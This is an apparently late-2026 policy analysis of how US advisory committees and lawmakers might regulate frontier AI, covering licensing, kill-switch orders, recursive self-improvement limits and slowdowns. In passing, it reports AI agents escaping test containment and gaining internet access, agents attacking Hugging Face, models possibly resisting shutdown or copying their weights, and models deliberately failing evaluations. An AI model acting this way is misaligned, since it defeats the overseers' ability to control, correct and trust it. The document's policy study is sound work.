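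Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A standard that bound every frontier developer would spare the careful ones much of that disadvantage. It would also help against ordinary spies, even if AI never became able to build its own successor. A committee could recommend a binding standard now without settling the larger disputes about AI risk.

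### Licences above a compute threshold

In March 2024, two months before NAIAC called for a broad view of safety, the government received much more drastic advice in *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, which the State Department had commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small company. Its three authors worked on it for more than a year and spoke with more than 200 officials, experts and AI company employees. According to OODA Loop, the plan called for Congress to make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. A new federal agency would set the limit, which could, for example, be just above what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 and Google for Gemini. TIME, which obtained the plan before publication, reported that companies would also need the agency's permission to train models above a lower threshold.

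Congress did neither. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 and the largest Gemini model of the time took between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations to train. A cap just above that range would have outlawed every model now covered by California's and New York's safety laws, which apply only from 10^26 operations. The public would have avoided some of the dangers of 2026, but it would also have gone without the models that now find and repair software flaws, and foreign developers could have kept training larger models.

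De Mooy points out that developers could also add abilities afterwards through training that uses little computation. An agency could keep lowering the threshold, but it would cover a growing number of harmless models.

Amodei would prefer regulators to judge models by what they can do. Under his proposal, as Diario TI describes it, a qualified agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block a model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and regulators could forbid a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. This would in effect be licensing, though better targeted. A committee that wanted licensing should recommend this form, but only once testers can reliably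 tell whether a model has passed a threshold.

### Emergency shutdown orders

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made the largest AI developers build a "kill switch" and submit to outside audits. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he changed his mind after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests, and that in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draw up proposals, including some from the vetoed bill. The state published the results on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on them, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

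Under California's proposal, officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. The power is for cases where a company refuses to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

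Each company would also need a shutdown plan that an independent evaluator has checked. Wiblin adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that testers would look for ways the plan could fail, for instance if the model resisted or copied its weights elsewhere. This is probably the most useful part, because an official's order achieves nothing if the company can't carry it out.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 September that an internal research model had escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. The mechanism meant to stop it had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models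 continually try to break out. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August. It reported significant costs and delays, and estimated that its new monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These pauses are good evidence that a frontier company can survive stopping for days or weeks, but weaker evidence that companies will stop when they should, since both followed a break-out and OpenAI alone decided when each ended.

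### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

The federal government has already caused a shutdown of frontier models once, more or less by accident. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

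| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts Anthropic's foreign staff and "certain trusted partners" for Mythos only |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring general access |

Anthropic had added safeguards by the time Lutnick lifted the export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. In that narrow sense, the order may have worked. But Anthropic described the weaknesses as minor and common to other companies' models, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February,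 so some observers suspected that officials were singling the company out. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this was true, because the government had published no criteria.

The legal basis was also shaky. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets Commerce control emerging technologies, and on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide. Commerce itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that some members thought Commerce lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but Lutnick has withdrawn the order, so the courts may never decide whether it was legal.

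California's design looks fairly restrained by comparison, with a stated trigger, a quick route to court and a duty to lift the order. A committee should recommend that Congress create a federal power with the same limits and rule out using export controls as a substitute. Just Security similarly argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private, one-off orders to use.

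### AI that builds its successor

The proposals here look past today's use of AI in research to recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

California's experts propose requiring companies to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share. The company could still use the rest of its computing power for customers or for research that people direct. As Wiblin says, the difficulty is defining AI research so that companies can't just relabel it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the proposals, mentioning shutdown authority and incident reporting but not the cap.

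Amodei instead proposes that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable frontier model before using it to improve the next generation. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

He calls this a speed limit because, if each model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, a chain of models building models can have at most about four links a year. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26, which is hardly a limit. The wait slows development only slightly while new generations take many months, but slows it much more if they start arriving every few weeks, which is when people would most need time to examine them. It doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last, so one big jump could still surprise everyone.

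Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act treats recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Some members of Congress want to ban recursive self-improvement outright, but a ban would be hard to enforce without an agreed line between heavy assistance and full automation. A waiting period is easier to enforce, because investigators would only have to find out when training ended and whether anyone used the model for forbidden work during the wait.

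### A coordinated slowdown

Christiano argues that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management they would need to stop later, when it matters most. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

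Scientific American quoted a sceptic of Anthropic's proposal who thought that Elon Musk would never slow down, let alone China. It also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares a few days before making the proposal. The timing is a fair reason to examine Anthropic's interests, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The larger obstacle is checking that everyone complies. American officials could enforce a domestic slowdown by threatening legal action. To check China's compliance, they would need inspections, or technology that Fist and colleagues describe as still in its infancy. Power meters could help show whether a data centre is training a model, since training tends to use more electricity than answering users' questions, and in a different pattern. Inspectors could also rerun a small random sample of a data centre's work to see whether it matches what the operator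 declared. A cheater might disguise one kind of work as another, so an agreement would need to combine several methods.

By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the methods needed for an agreement to slow AI development. A computing cluster for testing those methods might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the harm of discovering too late that no agreement is possible. A committee that opposes any slowdown today could still recommend funding the cluster.

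### The antitrust problem

A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but agreeing with a rival to slow down is much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. A safety motive may not help, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that letting engineers compete on price would endanger the public.

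On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Statements in favour of a policy are weak evidence of a secret deal, and companies may lawfully lobby together for a law. But the lawsuit will probably make the companies' lawyers more nervous about safety talks.

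Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow such talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust guidance is the better first step. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could state that companies may share details of break-outs, security methods and test results, but may not use those exchanges to discuss prices or release dates. This would cover most of what safety teams need. But it would not stop customers from suing, so it would be too weak to protect companies that agreed to a joint pause. For that, the President could use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust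 suits if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. A law that slowed every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another.

### The administration's case against new powers

President Trump rejects a slowdown. When he announced what became the Super Intelligence Force, he called fears of superintelligence a hoax and said that AI could make up as much as 25% of the country's economy, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. He wrote that the government would watch for bad conduct using "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System".

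Scott Kupor gave a fuller version of the argument to CNBC in October. He said companies are responsible for making sure their products are safe before release, and pointed to product liability and corporate responsibility laws, MeriTalk reported. Executives who believe they are releasing something they can't control should take those laws seriously. Kupor added that there is "no magical kill switch" that would keep America's adversaries from advancing if America slowed down.

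The case against new government powers over frontier AI is stronger than its critics tend to admit. California's Attorney General has already sued OpenAI under existing law over its agents' cyberattacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training without a law requiring it. Officials used a strong power clumsily in the export-control order, and a new licensing agency might be just as clumsy, and slower.

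The main objection to relying on liability is that lawsuits come after the harm. A company worth $1.3 trillion, as Anthropic was at its stock market debut in November, can pay for a lot of damage, so the threat of liability should make it more careful. But no payment can undo a pandemic, and the company's shares might be worth very little after one. Criminal law often depends on intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. Amodei also argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. He would keep civil liability alongside new rules, so companies that complied could still be sued.

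Both sides agree on more about China than they seem to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and it calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". It favors keeping export controls on chips so that the United States has time to be careful. If CAISI's May estimate of an eight-month lead over DeepSeek is about right, one 60-day delay would use up about a quarter of that lead. Repeated delays could use up the rest unless something also slowed China, which is the administration's best argument against a permanent American slowdown. It is a poor argument against securing model weights, since China could benefit from a stolen model without waiting to develop its own.

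### A recommendation with a trigger

Committee members who disagree about how fast AI will improve may still agree on what they would do if it improved quickly. In August, Anthropic's own tests suggested that AI progress had sped up, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent change. A committee doesn't have to decide which is right. Fist and colleagues suggest that concrete thresholds could let the two sides compromise, since people who expect a threshold never to be reached give up little by accepting a rule tied to it. OpenAI already has a small rule of this kind, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false.

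For automated research, a committee could recommend this:

> Congress should pass a law in 2027 that restricts a frontier developer's automated AI research only after its best model reaches a measured threshold. Every three months, CAISI should pick 200 research tasks at random from each developer's recent work, each of which would take a skilled person four to eight hours. The developer's best model should attempt them, and an independent evaluator should check the results. If the model completes at least 80% of the tasks without human help, the developer must wait 60 days after training each more capable model before using it to develop a successor. During the wait, the developer may still sell the new model and use it for safety and security work. The Secretary of Commerce may extend a wait once, by 30 days, but must give written reasons, which the developer can challenge in court. The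 law should expire after three years unless Congress renews it.

OpenAI's agents had reached a 35% success rate on tasks of that length by October 2026. If their odds of success keep growing as they have since March, they will reach 80% around September 2027. Naam's stricter figures, combined with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, give a date of early 2028. Both dates are rough, but either leaves Congress little time to write a law after the warning arrives, which is the reason to pass the law beforehand.

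With 200 tasks, luck would not often decide the result. A model with a true success rate of 75% would cross the line by chance about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% would fall short about 2% of the time. Cheating is a bigger concern. A developer could enter a weaker model, or the model itself might deliberately do badly. The evaluator would need nearly the same access as an employee, and California's proposed reports on computing would provide a useful check. If a company spent most of its research computing on AI-run experiments while its best model kept failing the test, investigators would have good reason to look closer.

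The choice of 80% is a judgement. At that level, people would mostly be choosing the tasks and checking the results. A committee more worried about sudden progress could reasonably choose 50%. The rule does fairly well on the Institute for Progress's tests, because it leaves existing products alone and costs little more than the testing if the threshold is never reached. Its main weakness is that it would not bind Chinese developers. The committee should therefore include funding for verification methods in the same recommendation, so that if an American company crosses the threshold, the President can propose a matching limit to China and have some way to check compliance.

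## How does advice become an executive order or a law?

A committee's advice can end up in an executive order, in guidance to federal agencies, in the annual defence act, in a law of its own or in a budget. An executive order is usually the quickest of these, and the easiest for a later president to cancel. Within two years, NAIAC saw its advice taken up in an executive order and a new president cancel that order.

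### Executive orders

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, five months after NAIAC published its first annual report. In its second report, under the heading "Adoptions to Date", NAIAC paired nine pieces of advice from the first with later White House actions, though some pairs match much better than others.

| NAIAC's first report (May 2023) | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Match |
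|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers in federal agencies | Required one at each agency | Close |
| Carry out the existing plan for a National AI Research Resource | Launched a pilot | Close |
| An Emerging Technology Council to coordinate technology policy | Created a White House council for AI only | Partial |
| At least three agencies to try NIST's risk framework and report within a year | Called on a range of agencies to adopt the framework | Partial |
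| Fewer visa barriers for foreign AI experts | Told Homeland Security to review and clarify its policies | Partial |
| A federal academy to train digital specialists | Sought faster hiring of AI specialists | Loose |
| A multinational AI research institute based in the US | Told the State Department to lead work on an international framework | Loose |
| An international coalition on AI for climate goals | Told the Energy Department to expand AI partnerships, partly for clean energy | Loose |
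| A rights-based approach, including workers' rights | Made civil rights and workers' rights guiding principles | Close, but only four members had called for it |

Even the close matches are weak evidence of the committee's influence, because the ideas were already circulating. Biden's order credits the research resource to a separate task force, which Congress had created in 2020. President Trump had told agencies in December 2020 to name officials responsible for trustworthy AI, and the health department had a chief AI officer by 2021. Congress had ordered NIST to write the risk framework, and the Biden White House had published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022.

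The committee's more unusual proposals were the least likely to be adopted. Biden's order had no digital academy, no climate coalition and no one-year trial of the framework. This suggests that NAIAC mostly supported what officials already wanted to do. NAIAC also sent some advice to the wrong branch of government. It complained about the annual limit on H-1B work visas (65,000, plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees), which Congress sets and an executive order cannot raise.

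The committee's oddest claim is that the White House implemented its December 2023 recommendation to set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The Commerce Department had announced the institute a month before the committee recommended it.

Better evidence of influence would be a draft order that changed after officials read the report, an official's account of abandoning a different plan, or an unusual detail that appeared in the committee's work before it appeared in the order. NAIAC offered none of these, although it wrote that the order and other recent actions had "fulfilled and operationalized" many of the priorities in its first report. Influence can also leave no trace, for instance when an official uses a committee's endorsement to win an argument with the budget office. The committee's best evidence came from the Senate, where in 2024 the sponsors of the Future of AI Innovation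 Act cited its work as a foundation for their bill, which Congress never passed.

### Agency guidance, and what survived January 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. This ended the requirement that companies report on their largest models, but federal agencies kept their chief AI officers.

The chief AI officers stayed because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued a memo in April 2025 that gave agencies 60 days to keep or appoint one. The memo replaced OMB's March 2024 guidance, which had set out the officers' duties. It put more emphasis on agencies adopting AI quickly, whereas Biden's officers had also been there to manage its risks, so an officer could keep the same title and do a noticeably different job.

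The status of the officers' joint council was less certain. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the council the main place for agencies to coordinate their use of AI. But at the time MeriTalk could find no sign that the council was meeting and could not identify its members, and OMB did not reply to a question about it.

NAIAC's other recommendations had mixed results. The research resource continued, and the National Science Foundation announced a permanent operations centre for it. NIST's risk framework also survived because it has a basis in statute, although the Action Plan directed NIST to delete its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On visas, Trump did the opposite of what NAIAC had recommended, imposing a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions in September 2025. The proposals that lasted were mostly those that Congress had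 already written into law or that a president who wanted more AI could use.

### Rewriting the advice for a new president

NAIAC adapted quickly. MeriTalk reported that on 28 January 2025, eight days after the revocation, it approved a draft report for Trump with 10 focus areas. The first areas are the workforce, AI literacy and education, and AI governance, which includes safety, is eighth.

The draft presents much of the committee's earlier advice as continuing the policies of Trump's first term. NAIAC cited his 2019 and 2020 executive orders in the footnotes and recommended a senior White House technology post like the one Michael Kratsios had held. It also incorrectly wrote that Trump signed the law creating the committee on 20 December 2019. Congress passed that law over his veto just over a year later.

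The safety advice became more commercial in tone. NAIAC argued that the AI market would struggle without safety benchmarks because investors and customers wouldn't trust the products. It asked for guidelines on model security and a significant increase in the AI Safety Institute's budget, but again gave no target for the budget. It contrasted the institute's funding with the roughly $290 billion of venture capital invested in AI over five years. Some of the other proposals were more precise than before, such as one for a small business task force that would have a director within 180 days.

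Several of these ideas reappear in the Action Plan. The House Science Committee's summary of the plan includes a national system for evaluating AI, a lasting version of the research resource, AI skills in schools and a stronger federal response to AI incidents. On foreign policy, NAIAC wanted countries to align their approaches to AI governance, while the White House wanted to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Unlike NAIAC's draft, the plan also calls for federally funded research institutions to screen orders of synthetic DNA as a precaution against biological weapons.

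The overlap is again poor evidence of influence, because many others had asked for the same things. The White House had received more than 10,000 public comments on the plan, and a House task force had published 89 recommendations in December 2024, including better evaluations, AI education and more computing power for researchers. It is impossible to tell from the plan alone whether anyone in the White House had read NAIAC's draft.

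### The annual defence bill

Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the National Defense Authorization Act, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* counts 37 sections on AI in the act for fiscal year 2026. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so a clause that gets into the final text almost always becomes law.

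The hard part is getting the clause into the bill. A member can add it in committee or propose it as an amendment. Leaders of the two chambers then negotiate a single text, and they usually need the consent of other committees whose subjects it covers. Three bills to restrict China's access to AI chips and chip-making equipment reached this stage in late 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to drop a similar measure at the same stage.

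Two commissions have used the defence bill far better than NAIAC. The former spokesperson of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) told The Batch, in *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, that Congress put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the 2021 defence act. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up in 2018 to devise a strategy against cyberattacks, got about 25 of its 82 recommendations into the same act, including one to create the post of National Cyber Director.

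| | NAIAC | NSCAI | Solarium Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | President and agencies | President and Congress | President and Congress |
| Sitting members of Congress | None | None | Four, including both co-chairs |
| Draft legislation | Not in its main safety advice | In its final report | More than 50 proposals |
| Effort after reporting | Listed matching actions | Six months of work with Congress, the White House and the Pentagon | A successor group that reports on progress each year |

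The Solarium's four legislators could propose its clauses themselves, argue for them in private negotiations and then vote for them. Its co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, both sat on the armed services committees that write the defence bill. NSCAI had no legislators among its members, but its *Letter from the Executive Director* says that legislators and their staff worked closely with it. Its final report came with draft legislation and a table of funding requests, both listed in NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints*. After publication, its commissioners concentrated on getting specific proposals into the next defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

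A commission that drafts the text itself saves a congressional office weeks of work, and it has to decide which agency acts, under what authority and by what date. NAIAC avoided those decisions in May 2024.

The counts warrant some of the same scepticism as NAIAC's list, since they come mainly from people connected with the commissions. NSCAI's spokesperson also credited it with the State Department's new cyberspace bureau, which the Solarium had recommended too. But a statutory clause that follows a commission's published text is much better evidence of influence than a recommendation's resemblance to an executive order.

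Even these successes have proved fragile. MeriTalk reported that in August 2021 the Solarium's staff judged 22% of the original recommendations fully implemented. That rose to 48% in 2024 and then fell to 35% in 2025, according to HSToday's *U.S. Cybersecurity Progress Stalls* (2025). Nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations lost that status. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) counts another 34% as nearly implemented. The group suggests restoring money to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the State Department, among other repairs. An office that Congress creates by law achieves little if a later government cuts its staff.

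### Why do some commissions succeed?

For *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, examined several dozen US national security commissions from the 1980s onwards and interviewed many of the people involved. He found that commissions set up in response to a crisis were more likely to bring about reform. Commissions with narrow tasks also tended to do better than those with broad ones, and commissions created by the executive branch did better than those created by Congress. Part of the explanation is that politicians take less of a risk by backing a reform when respected people from both parties have agreed on it.

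A crisis can help turn a neglected recommendation into law. In early 2001 a panel led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, recommended a new agency for homeland security. The White House showed little interest. After the attacks of 11 September the proposal gained support, though it had hardly changed, and in November 2002 Congress created a department along similar lines.

Tama's finding about crises could partly reflect what politicians already intended. A president who has decided to act after a disaster may appoint a commission to settle the details, but would have acted anyway. The Solarium is also an exception to most of the pattern, since Congress created it, its task was broad and no single disaster prompted it. Its sitting legislators and draft bills probably made up for this.

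NAIAC had almost none of these advantages. It is a permanent committee with 13 headings to cover, and no crisis led to its creation. PCAST's risk report starts from a better position because the White House requested it a few months after the attack on Hugging Face and limited it to three areas.

### How California's experts shaped SB 53

California offers a clearer case of advice becoming a law on frontier AI. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the kill switch bill, in September 2024, he asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. The group published a draft in March 2025 and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. It took no position on any particular bill but favoured more disclosure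 by developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced its successor, SB 53, in January 2025 as little more than a statement of intent. In late February he added whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, after the experts' final report, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, and said he was drawing on the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed the bill that September. The law's opening findings mention the experts' group by name.

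This is much better evidence of influence than NAIAC has. The bill changed after the report, in the direction the experts recommended, and its author credited them. But SB 1047 had already contained incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so the experts didn't originate either idea. Their main contribution was probably to identify a version that Newsom could accept, which was easier because he had chosen them. They didn't get everything. Wiener's July version would have required large developers to hire outside auditors from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote.

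### A standalone bill in Congress

A standalone AI bill may have to pass through several committees in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it could have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so they split most of it into 11 bills. The ones assigned to the House Science Committee cleared it over the summer, but by 17 September none had reached a vote of the full House. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" and hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

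The draft's plan to give the Commerce Department's testing centre a basis in law built on the House task force's work, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. All 24 of the task force's members were sitting members of Congress. Some of them also put more than 20 earlier proposals into another bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, in April 2026. Having legislators on an advisory body evidently helps to get bills written, but the Solarium's members could also use a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway.

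The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, whose original draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. Unions and safety groups objected, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

Attempts at preemption, where a federal law displaces state ones, have repeatedly failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters then tried and failed to put preemption into the 2026 defence bill. In December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an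 outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. That will please the states, but it gives companies less reason to support the bill, since they most wanted a single national rulebook.

### Appropriations

NAIAC's advice has had the least visible effect on funding, despite its repeated requests for money for the AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the House draft of June 2026 would have authorized $100 million a year for three years for the institute's successor. The bill that came out of committee authorized a fifth of that, and the actual appropriation is even smaller.

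An advisory committee that wants its recommendations funded has to persuade Congress's appropriations committees as well as those that authorize programmes. Appropriators work to an annual calendar and compare each request with everything else in the same bill. NSCAI's funding table suited that process because each line gave them a number to accept or cut.

### What could pass in 2027?

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. That is enough to pass bills in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

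The party is not yet united on what to pass. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should displace state ones. The main proposals range widely:

| Proposal | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Science Committee bills from the Great American AI Act | Fund research and give the testing centre a basis in law | Must start again in the new Congress |
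| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan is revising it | Require audits and incident reports, and add rules for AI that improves itself | Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December |
| SAFE AI Act, from Senator Mark Warner | Have NIST lead a process to test and verify models | Needs staff and money that NIST lacks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | Gaps in what it covers |
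| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced AI until a new safety agency exists | Near-certain veto |

Expert advice could still improve the kill switch bill, for example. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Under the bill, a company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began in a test, and an unreleased model did most of the damage, so the bill might not have applied.

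Trump is willing to sign some bills that Democrats support. On 3 December he signed a bipartisan law that speeds up permits for energy projects and requires new data centres to plan to cover the cost of the electricity they need (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). That law served his aim of building more data centres, whereas compulsory testing would restrict companies he has encouraged to police themselves. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats might align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. The framework covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, so safety rules for frontier models would have to be added to such a deal.

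The defence bill remains the best route into law. The 2021 bill, which included advice from both commissions, became law after the House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13 to override Trump's veto. Wiblin proposes using bills of this kind to fund CAISSI properly, because they are hard for a president to reject. Incident reporting and security for model weights could also plausibly be included, since both bear directly on national defence. A licensing system would be much harder to include, and any committee with jurisdiction over part of it could object.

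Even the defence bill can be delayed. The Senate failed to begin debate on the 2027 version in July 2026, when a motion that needed 60 votes got 50, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The dispute was over Iran and the level of military spending, not the AI clauses.

Wiblin expects that stronger rules will need another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, and argues that people should draft good legislation before it comes. The history of the homeland security proposal supports drafting early, and the hurried kill switch bill is a cautionary example. The timing is fairly good for the 2028 defence bill. The armed services committees usually write their versions in spring or summer. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section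 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), and the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end less than two weeks later. If PCAST's report arrives by then with draft clauses attached, congressional staff will have time to use them.

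## Can a committee's advice be independent of the companies?

The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Outside experts depend on those companies for access to unreleased models, and sometimes for computing power or money. A committee might need some of these people to interpret test results correctly, but one full of them might avoid advice that would cost the companies money. The President can also put pressure on a committee, because he or his officials usually choose its members and decide whether it meets.

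### Who sits on the two committees?

NAIAC had 23 members when it gave its safety advice in May 2024, and slightly more than half came from industry. PCAST, which is to write the White House's report on AI risk, has a much larger industry majority.

| Main employer or background | NAIAC, May 2024 | PCAST, known members in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company or investment firm | 11 | 12 |
| Software trade association | 1 | 0 |
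| University | 6 | 1 |
| Non-profit or labour body | 5 | 0 |
| Former government official | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 14 |

The PCAST figures cover the 13 people named in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) and Pam Bondi, the former Attorney General, who joined in May. They leave out the co-chairs, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios.

NAIAC's company members had varied interests. Only James Manyika of Google and Jack Clark of Anthropic worked for one of today's leading frontier developers. Others came from older software companies such as IBM and SAS, or from start-ups. One start-up, Credo AI, sells software for managing AI risk, so stricter rules would probably bring it customers.

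PCAST's members have closer ties to the frontier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both signed the White House Accord, so they will help judge risks that their own companies have promised to control. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) lists many of the members' ties to AI. Nvidia gets nearly 90% of its revenue from data centres and AI, so slower AI development would hurt it directly. Marc Andreessen's investment firm owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz are both from Oracle, which has a deal with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years. Jacob DeWitte, who runs a nuclear power company, has an agreement to supply Meta's data centres. The claim that all 13 have a stake in AI is less convincing for John Martinis, a physicist whose start-up works on quantum computing, but it is hard to dispute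 for most of the others.

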